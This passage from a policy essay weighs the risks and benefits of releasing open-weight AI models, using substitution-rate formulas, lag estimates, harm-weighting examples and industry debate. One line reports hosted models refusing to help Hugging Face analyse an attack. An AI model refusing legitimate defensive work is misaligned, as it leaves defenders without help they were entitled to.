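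The access effect eventually lets poorer actors train a comparable model themselves. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, which together cut the cost of a given result by about three-quarters each year. At that pace, a group with the engineers and data could train a model as good as GPT-4 for $1 million after 3.4 years and for $10,000 after 6.7 years.

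Neither group had to wait that long, because DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model 21 months after GPT-4 came out. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. For anyone without a large budget, what other developers publish has mattered far more than the falling cost of training.

### Whether small budgets catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead unless they hit a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, argue that the lead will shrink anyway, because extra computation helps less and less. They compare a "meek" model, which someone trains on a constant budget of $1,000, with a leading model whose developer starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. They measure both by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text:

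loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of it can bring the loss below 1.7, and halving the part above 1.7 takes almost 90 times as much. The $1,000 budget buys more every year, since better chips and algorithms help everyone. With these values, the gap between the two models peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader spends about $70,000. After ten years it has shrunk to 0.09, although the leader then spends over $300 million. An older estimate of how quickly computation reduces loss would put the peak at about ten years.

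Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that customers could rent, those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly narrowed the gap with the best ones. But when they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their argument also assumes that developers train models to imitate a fixed body of human writing. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from practice tasks, as GLM-5.3 did when Z.AI improved its hacking ability.

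A year later, a team that included all three of those researchers showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the answer depends on the measure. They proved that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, but that it never closes on most measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

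The same two models can therefore seem to converge or move apart, depending on the measure. Suppose a small developer's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.1%, and both then become ten times as reliable. On ten-step tasks, the leader's advantage in success rate falls from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9. But the longest task each can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 for the small developer's model, and from 693 to 6,931 for the leader's.

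The argument that a capability would have spread anyway is stronger for some dangers than for others. Guiding a novice through a known laboratory procedure takes a certain level of skill, and once small developers' models reach that level, a better model adds little harm. Fogelson and colleagues contrast this with harms that depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on whether the attacker can outpace active defenders. In those cases, an attacker with last year's capability may fail against defenders with this year's. They also warn that small developers can fall further behind for years, even on measures where they eventually catch up.

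### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. An open model with a slightly lower score could count as having caught up if the difference might be due to chance. If it had to score higher than the closed model, the average lag would be six months. By Epoch AI's usual method, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models have recently fallen slightly further behind.

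Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about four to eight months. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In a separate evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. At that lag, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

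*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, counting the days between an open model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because of the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks makers of open models may do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones. The lag also differs by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months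 in hacking. All these figures leave out models that laboratories have trained but not released.

How long an actor waits depends on what it needs, so its wait can differ from these lags. A lag also keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and with no better open model since, it was 93 days behind by 3 December. A firm that is happy with hosted access didn't have to wait. A firm that needed weights as good as Claude Fable 5.1 waited 64 days, and one that needs the level of Fable 5.2 is still waiting. A hobbyist with one gaming card may wait months longer for a model that fits on it.

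The lag between closed and open models also doesn't measure a release's effect, which depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for an open model of the same quality. If two developers are about to publish equally good models, withholding one changes almost nothing, even if both trail the closed frontier by eight months. Withholding a model could matter a great deal if its developer is far ahead of other open developers, even if the model trails the closed frontier by only two months.

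### Adding rivals' releases to the calculation

The basic formula used a single substitution rate for each actor. To see how much depends on other developers, we can split that rate in two. Let a be the actor's own rate, from training, theft or anything else it can do for itself, and let m be the rate at which rivals publish comparable weights, which is the same for everyone. If both rates are constant and independent, a release adds this much after t years, for an actor who can use the model fully:

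e^(−(a + m)t)

The rates in the table are invented for illustration. The small group can't get the capability on its own (a = 0), while the capable state would find a substitute in six months on average even if nobody published anything (a = 2). A comparable open model arrives after six months on average when m = 2, and after two years when m = 0.5.

| Rivals' rate | Actor | Added after one year | Extra months of use in that year |
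|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | Small group | 0.135 | 5.2 |
| m = 2 | Capable state | 0.018 | 2.9 |
| m = 0.5 | Small group | 0.61 | 9.4 |
| m = 0.5 | Capable state | 0.08 | 4.4 |

If rivals publish often, by the end of the year the release seems to have given both the state and the small group little they wouldn't have had anyway. If rivals publish rarely, the same seems true of the state, but the small group keeps most of its gain. In both cases, the group's gain after one year is about 7.4 times the state's, because rivals' releases shrink both gains in the same proportion.

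If a group has no other route to the capability, whether it would have gained it anyway depends entirely on what other developers publish. If they all stopped publishing, m would be zero and the release would still add 1 after one or two years. Training would eventually become cheap enough for the group to develop the capability itself, but with a budget of $10,000 that could take most of a decade.

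### How dependable the next release is

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so m depends heavily on Chinese government policy. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise that releases would continue. Webster disagrees, pointing out that the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed, and that Xi asked for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. It could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to release.

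Webster thinks open releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and staff to start-ups, and putting pressure on American companies' prices. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end the releases, because the state already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise, and the best models need expensive hardware. He considers it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would end them.

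The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that open releases are a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and that "the monetization phase has begun". The committee is hostile to China's AI industry, but if it is right about the motive, the releases could become more limited once enough customers depend on them. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October would give officials a way to slow releases without banning them.

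Companies can also hold models back themselves, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Its two-week delay made little difference to m, but a company that delays a release for safety testing may find a reason not to release the model.

US policy also affects the supply. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. Moonshot reportedly expects to make major releases half as often, or less, if it loses that access entirely. If Moonshot were the only rival and each of its releases were good enough, halving them would lower m from 2 to 1 and raise the small group's gain after a year from 0.135 to 0.37. The rule could also encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models, which is one reason to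 let other people run the weights.

Open-weight releases have continued so far, and they now come from more places. In late 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. Mozilla reported in September that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights and that Washington had considered a ban and decided against it. On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, now the best American open-weight model on the index that Raschka uses. It is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese release stopped tomorrow, the capability floor could therefore keep rising with a delay of about three months, provided that American companies kept publishing at the same pace. They might not, because competition from China is one of their reasons to publish.

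I think developers will very likely release better open models over the next year, but it is much less certain that they will release the most dangerous capabilities. If a model could clearly help people make biological weapons, its developer and its government would have unusually strong reasons to keep it private, even if they had allowed earlier models to be released. An analyst who estimates m from ordinary releases will therefore tend to overstate it for the most dangerous capabilities, and so understate how much publishing those capabilities would add.

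Uncertainty about m also makes a release matter more than you would estimate from a single best guess. Suppose there is a 70% chance that rivals keep publishing at m = 2 and a 30% chance that they slow to m = 0.5. The small group's expected gain after a year is then 0.28, about twice what it would be if m were certain to be 2.

### Small steps and a rising baseline

Even if each release adds little to what is already public, a series of releases can add a lot. Critics compare this to a frog that stays in slowly heating water because no single change alarms it. Tse and colleagues raise the same worry about comparing each new model only with earlier ones. Epoch AI's scores for five open-weight models show how this could happen.

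| Model | Weights published | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Each model beat the one before it by less than four points, and their ranges overlap so much that a reviewer could have called every step marginal. Over eleven months, though, the score rose by 9.4 points, more than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. These scores measure general ability, so they don't show that the danger rose by the same amount. But a reviewer who compared each model's dangerous abilities only with its predecessor's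 could miss a large change in the same way.

The reasoning can also become circular. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against existing open models, Reflection AI then judged Beam against a group that included gpt-oss, and the next developer can add Beam to its own baseline. Each comparison may be correct, but nobody in this process asks whether the releases as a whole were a good idea.

The problem is worse when developers cite releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose only two developers can build a certain model, and each expects the other to publish it at a rate of 2 per year. Each calculates that its own release adds only 0.135 to the small group's chance of having the model after a year, so both publish. The group would have had no chance of getting the model if both had held back, so the two releases together add 1. The two assessments account for only 0.27 of that, leaving 0.73 uncounted. Each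 developer's forecast also came true partly because the other made the same forecast.

A fixed baseline, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, would catch both kinds of error. But it can make a developer seem responsible for everything its rivals released in the meantime, and withholding one more model won't undo those releases. It would be more informative to report both what the model adds to the weights already in circulation and how far the whole series of releases has raised the capability floor since a fixed date. The baseline for the next release should include weights that people have already downloaded, but it should not treat a rival's future release as certain, since the rival can still change its mind.

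### What one developer's restraint changes

The usual reply is that a developer that keeps its model private gives up users and influence without stopping open releases, because someone else soon publishes a similar model. Heim and Pilz partly support this in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They expect capabilities to spread even if the leading developers never share their models.

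The argument that the capability would have spread anyway is stronger when more developers can publish it. Suppose four developers would each independently publish a comparable model at a rate of 0.5 per year. The chance that a small group relying on these releases still has no such model after a year is 13.5%. If one of the four drops out, the chance rises to 22%. With only two developers, one dropping out would raise it from 37% to 61%. One developer's restraint can therefore change a lot when there are only two, though it changes little when there are many.

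The effect of a release also depends on whether the model is better than existing open models. Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, so Amazon would not have lowered the general capability floor by keeping Ergo private. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, no other open model was as good, and none had matched it a month later. Publishing it therefore raised the floor by at least a month's progress, and possibly much more.

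Even a short delay in a capability's spread can be useful if people use the time. Pilz and colleagues emphasise the period between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people, when governments and defenders can prepare. Because publishing an advanced model's weights ends this period at once, they advise developers to be cautious about doing so and to give vetted researchers access instead.

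One proposal is for leading developers to pause together when they find a capability too dangerous. This would keep each developer from publishing because it expects the others to, but it works only while few developers have the capability. More developers gain it gradually as training gets cheaper. Publishing the weights can increase their number suddenly, because anyone with enough chips and engineers can then train the model further. A release that seemed harmless because rivals were close behind can therefore make the next release harder to hold back.

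## Weighing the actors against each other

An open-weight release may help a small criminal group far more than it helps a state, yet most of the resulting harm may still come from the state, because a state can do much more damage with a slight improvement. Criminal groups may instead do most of the harm because there are so many of them. The release also helps people who defend against both, so judging it as a whole requires adding up all these effects.

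### Adding up the gains

For each kind of actor that might do harm, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

- how many such actors could use the model;
- the share of them who would misuse it;
- how much the model raises each one's chance of success;
- the harm from one success.

The analyst adds up the results for the actors, then subtracts the release's benefits, including the harm that newly equipped defenders prevent. Each actor's chance of success has to be counted as counterfactual uplift, which is the increase over its chance with the best substitute.

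Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 small groups could run a new model and 1% of them would use it to attack someone. Five hostile states would also use it to attack. Over the next year, the model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, but a state's attack does a hundred times as much harm as a small group's.

| Actor | Number who would misuse the model | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Expected added harm |
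|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| States | 5 | 0.1 points | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

Each state adds 1,000 units of expected harm and each group only 10, but there are so many groups that they account for two-thirds of the total. This ranking depends on the assumption that 1% of the groups would attack someone. If only 0.4% would, the groups together would add 4,000 units, less than the states, and nobody knows people's intentions well enough to tell 0.4% from 1%.

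The expected total also doesn't show how likely each kind of disaster is or how large it would be. There is a 63% chance that at least one small group succeeds because of the release, but only a 0.5% chance that a state does. Someone who most wants to avoid a disaster causing a million units of harm may worry more about states, even though the expected harm from them is half that from small groups.

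Defenders can offset the added 15,000 units of harm more easily when attackers already do a lot of harm. If existing attacks cause 100,000 units a year, the new total is 115,000, and better-equipped defenders can offset the increase by preventing 13% of that total. If existing attacks cause only 1,000 units, defenders have to prevent 94% of the new total. Cybercrime is more like the first case. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate its existing damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological attacks have been rare, so defenders have little existing harm to prevent, and a release that helps both attackers and defenders is harder to justify.

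The other benefits, such as cheaper software or better research, can only be weighed against the harm if both are in the same units. Greenblatt did this by putting a dollar value on the deaths he expected from open releases. Choosing that value is a moral judgement that no test of a model can settle.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Murray and colleagues used this method for nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage, first with little or no AI and then with AI. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale.

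AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The baseline was attackers who had almost no AI, so these results would overstate what one more open-weight release adds.

The most useful finding here is that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. Most tests of AI models help estimate the chance of success, which experts already agree on most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* addresses the same problem for biology, using past cases and expert estimates to turn a model's test results into an estimate of overall risk.

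*Who Should We Fear More* compares weak and powerful actors in biology by modeling an attack as a chain of steps in which an actor must succeed at every step. Powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step. On these assumptions, a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, but weak actors quickly become more likely as the number of steps falls.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 small groups each have a 50% chance of completing any one step, and five states each have a 95% chance.

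| Steps in the attack | Expected successes by small groups | Expected successes by states |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 4.1 |

A model that reliably handles eight of the twelve steps would multiply the groups' expected successes by 256 and the states' by only 1.5. A model that only gives better advice on one step would change little for either. This fits the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices with cell culture but most of them still failed to assemble DNA.

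The example assumes that all 1,000 groups try, which is its most contested number. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced actors. On this view, past bioterrorism was rare and ineffective mainly because the technology was hard to use, and many people would try if it became easy. The opposing view is that few people want to kill on that scale, given that terrorists seldom use even the simple methods they already have.

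If difficulty has held people back, releasing a better model increases both the number who try and the share who succeed. If few people want to do it, the number who try stays small however good the model is. The neglect of simple methods favours the second reading, but not by enough to be reassuring, because one success in biology could be enough for a catastrophe.

### When publication helps defence

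In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when published research helps defenders more than attackers. They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defence, because a vendor that learns of the flaw can usually write a fix and send it to every customer at little cost. Publication helps defence much less in biology, because learning how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't produce a vaccine, and a vaccine takes a long time to develop, manufacture and give to billions of people. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about openness from software security, and warned that its favourable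 conclusion about publication might not carry over to AI.

The same open-weight model can help with both kinds of work, so the answer can depend on how it is used. Even in software, the result is favourable only if people install fixes.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who gain the most because they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. The same middle group tends to gain most from downloaded weights. Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging the effect on all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. That counts against a common defence of open releases, that hostile states already have comparable models, because this defence does not cover actors weaker than a state.

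They consider people outside science who might discover the same thing independently, but disregard the excuse that another researcher would publish it anyway. That excuse is circular in the same way as two developers each releasing a model because they expect the other to.

Helping the weaker side also doesn't guarantee less harm. Commey gives the example of cheap drones, which first helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger, better-equipped opponent. Then both sides adopted them, and cheap attacks began to force expensive countermeasures. An open-weight release can likewise narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing the total damage both can do.

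### A threshold for release

Commey turns this weighing into a formula for choosing between hosted access and open release. Withholding the model prevents less harm when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, while everyone else still goes without the model. Commey's third proposition is that, with everything else fixed, the better choice can switch from hosted access to open release once the adversaries' substitution rate rises past a threshold.

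The threshold is ρ × θ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate. To find θ (theta), take the net yearly cost of a release if adversaries could never get a substitute, and divide it by the yearly harm they would do with the model. With invented numbers and Commey's discount rate of 0.35:

1. Sophisticated adversaries with the model would do 10 units of harm a year.
2. A release would also add 3 units a year of misuse by opportunists, and the equivalent of 1 unit a year because nobody can withdraw the weights.
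3. It would bring 8 units a year of extra defence and other benefits, compared with hosted access.
4. If the adversaries could never get a substitute, the release would cost 10 + 3 + 1 − 8 = 6 units a year, so θ is 0.6.
5. The threshold is 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or 0.525 per year, which is an average wait of about 23 months.

Release is the better choice if the adversaries would find a substitute in less than 23 months on average. If opportunists added 5 units instead of 3, that average would have to be under 9 months. If they added 7 or more, release would bring no net gain even if the adversaries already had an equal model. If the benefits exceeded 14 units, release would be better even if the adversaries could never get a substitute.

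If the claim that "China already has it" is true, the 10 units of harm in the example drop out of the sum, but the 8 units of benefits must still be weighed against the other 4 units of harm.

The threshold falls if wider access makes defence more productive. For example, volunteers who maintain an obscure program may fix flaws that no large security team would look for. If the extra users never install any protection, giving them access does not improve defence.

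### Why removable safeguards can still help

Commey assumes that sophisticated users remove a downloaded model's default safeguards and get its full value. Opportunists may not know how to remove them, or may not bother. Safeguards also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse an attack. Including safeguards in a release is worthwhile if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the loss of defensive uses and other benefits.

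In Commey's illustrative baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. If one unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of misuse a year but reduce defence by 0.20 units and other benefits by 0.06. On these figures alone, the safeguards are worth having if they deter at least 41% of opportunistic misuse.

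Deterrence probably declines after a release, as altered copies spread. Safeguards on a new model deter misuse mainly when the model can do something other models can't and no good altered copy is circulating yet. A deterrence figure of 62% might be right in the first week and far too high six months later.

### Comparing four policies

Commey's full simulation scores four policies, and only the differences between their scores are meaningful. Each score is the policy's benefits minus its harms over all future time, with later years counting for less and an extra penalty for irreversible losses. The penalty for attackers being ahead grows faster than their lead, so bad outcomes get extra weight.

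| Policy | Score with baseline values | Share of 2,048 settings in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or vetted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

With the baseline values, giving defenders a head start narrowly beats immediately publishing the weights with safeguards. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as advice because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum. Keeping a model exclusive for that long is also unrealistic when open models trail closed ones by months.

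The baseline is one set of assumptions, so Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards ranked first more often than any other policy, though not in a majority of cases. These results count how many of the chosen combinations favour each policy. They are not probabilities, and nobody knows which combination is closest to reality.

The amount of opportunistic misuse by casual attackers affected the choice more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries, such as states, could switch to another model. Hosted access won in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries switched most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they switched fastest. Policy debates nonetheless pay a great deal of attention to states.

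The general benefits of openness and the contribution of broad participation to defence mattered about as much. Hosted access fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as those benefits grew, and open weights with safeguards rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as broad participation contributed more to defence. In a separate test at the baseline values, Commey added delays before each side could use the published model. Immediate release with safeguards did better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did.

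The results also depend on how wide a range the analyst allows for each input. Hosted access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, almost level with the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards. The share for open weights with few restrictions rises from 0.5% to 10.6%. Wide ranges include more extreme cases, such as very severe or almost no opportunistic misuse, and these favour the two policies at the extremes.

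Commey varies the size of the general benefits but always assumes they are at least as great with open weights as with hosted access, which favours openness in every setting. This assumption is reasonable for privacy and local control, but doubtful for people who can't run a model themselves and get more from a good hosted service.

The main problem is a lack of data, which better simulations would not fix. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities. Four are how long adversaries wait for a substitute, how long defenders wait for one, how many attackers could act only if access were easy, and how often providers block defensive work. The other two concern what defenders achieve. One is how long it takes to turn access to a model into tested and installed protection. The other is how much extra defence wider participation produces, and whether a capability is easier to turn into attack or protection.

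The number of attackers that easy access would enable is probably the most valuable quantity to measure, because opportunistic misuse affects the result so strongly. It is also one of the hardest to measure, since these people haven't attacked anyone yet.

### The industry letter

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a public dispute over whether the US government should restrict open weights. On 24 July, NVIDIA published the industry's letter against restrictions with 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed later, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

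The letter accepts that developers can't control weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few can. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be stolen or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice.

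This case depends on the many defenders who have no good substitute for open weights, and on how quickly they turn a model into working protection. The Hugging Face incident supports it for a company with its own engineers. Evidence that most other defenders download models but don't repair their systems any faster would count strongly against it, as would evidence that vetted access protects them nearly as well. The letter's only example of attackers is in cybersecurity, where defence has its best chance, and it doesn't mention biology.

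### Amodei's reply

In a reply to critics that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei says he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones. He also wants stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Some critics had accused him of wanting to ban open-weight models, but he asked for neither a ban nor a special limit on open models near the frontier.

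His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States. That fear doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He also opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because a ban would do nothing to stop attackers.

His concern about releases themselves is mainly biological. He thinks capable models might let people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. His concern rests on small groups and individuals who could not make such a virus without help, and on how much harm one success would cause before a defence was ready. If neither novices nor small trained teams gained much from current models in laboratory trials, that would undermine his case. The 2025 trial is evidence of this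 kind, but it used older models and tested only novices. Much faster vaccines or reliable screening of DNA orders would also weaken his case.

Tests may not be able to settle whether open models are too risky, though Amodei wants them to. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tests also reveal little about how many people would misuse a model or what substitutes they have. Commey points out that these factors can justify different release decisions for two equally capable models. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because they threaten it too.

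In August he defended the idea on X, writing that rules should leave room for open weights while dealing with their particular risks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, replied that an agency to approve models would create queues and handicap the United States against China. Sacks called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

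Sacks's argument depends on how much harm could be done by the few companies and officials who would control closed models. Commey's simulation includes this as a possible loss from hosted access, covering political capture and a provider's security failures. As that loss increases across its range, the share of settings in which hosted access wins falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. Sacks's case for open weights would be weaker if they hardly spread power. Amodei argues that they spread it only partly, since people still need computing power to run them.

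Companies on both sides sell chips or hosted models and stand to gain from the policies they favour. OpenAI signed the letter but is reportedly still lobbying against open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Commey explains that a developer's preference is a poor guide in either direction, because a company that sells hosted access earns money from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, and a company that gains from wide adoption doesn't bear the harm from misuse.

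### The case against holding open models back

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Its examples of such measures outside the model include banks blocking transactions, security companies repairing flaws and suppliers controlling dangerous materials. It also argues that without open models at the frontier, small firms and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies.

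The argument depends on the claims that the best models give bad actors only a negligible advantage and that firms and agencies would lose a lot without open ones. Even in August 2025 the first claim was stronger for novices in biology than for hackers, and GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits has since made it doubtful for hacking. However, no serious attack with that model is publicly known, which is some evidence for the claim. Negligible advantages from each model can also add up to a large one over many releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. As for the second claim, most firms can already rent a better model than they can download, so they would lose much less without open models than a clinic or ministry that can't send its data to a provider.

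AI Frontiers and Amodei agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The article would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release, and Amodei opposes a ban. They could still disagree when an evaluation is inconclusive. AI Frontiers calls for strong evidence of harm before anyone restricts a model, while *Beyond the Binary* calls for credible evidence that developers can control the risks before anyone publishes one. If tests can't show that a model is safe and nobody has counted the people who would misuse it, many decisions will depend on which side has to prove its case.

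### The case for lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer may need to withhold an open model at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The provider of a hosted model can exclude some users, but published weights are available to every kind of actor. Developers should also judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a capable team could make from it.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, but the earlier example gives a rough estimate. Suppose a hosted provider keeps out 90% of the 1,000 small groups that would misuse a model. The remaining 100 then add 1,000 units of expected harm, instead of the 10,000 that all the groups would add. An open release would match that level of harm if it raised each group's chance of success by 0.01 points instead of 0.1. If the provider keeps out only 20% of the groups, the open model could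 raise it by 0.08 points, and the two thresholds would be nearly the same.

The case therefore depends on how many attackers hosted providers actually stop, and evidence that most get through would refute it. Safeguards hardly hindered the novices who answered written biology questions in 2025, and banned resellers have quickly returned. But newer filters, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, may be widening the difference between hosted and downloaded models. The case is weaker for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few small groups can run themselves.

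The framework allows the threshold to rise again as society gets better at withstanding attacks, for example through faster software repairs or compulsory checks on DNA orders. Open models can help with that by giving more defenders a model they can use. But countries differ widely in how well they are protected, so a model that is safe enough for one may be too dangerous for another, and people in both can download it on the same day.
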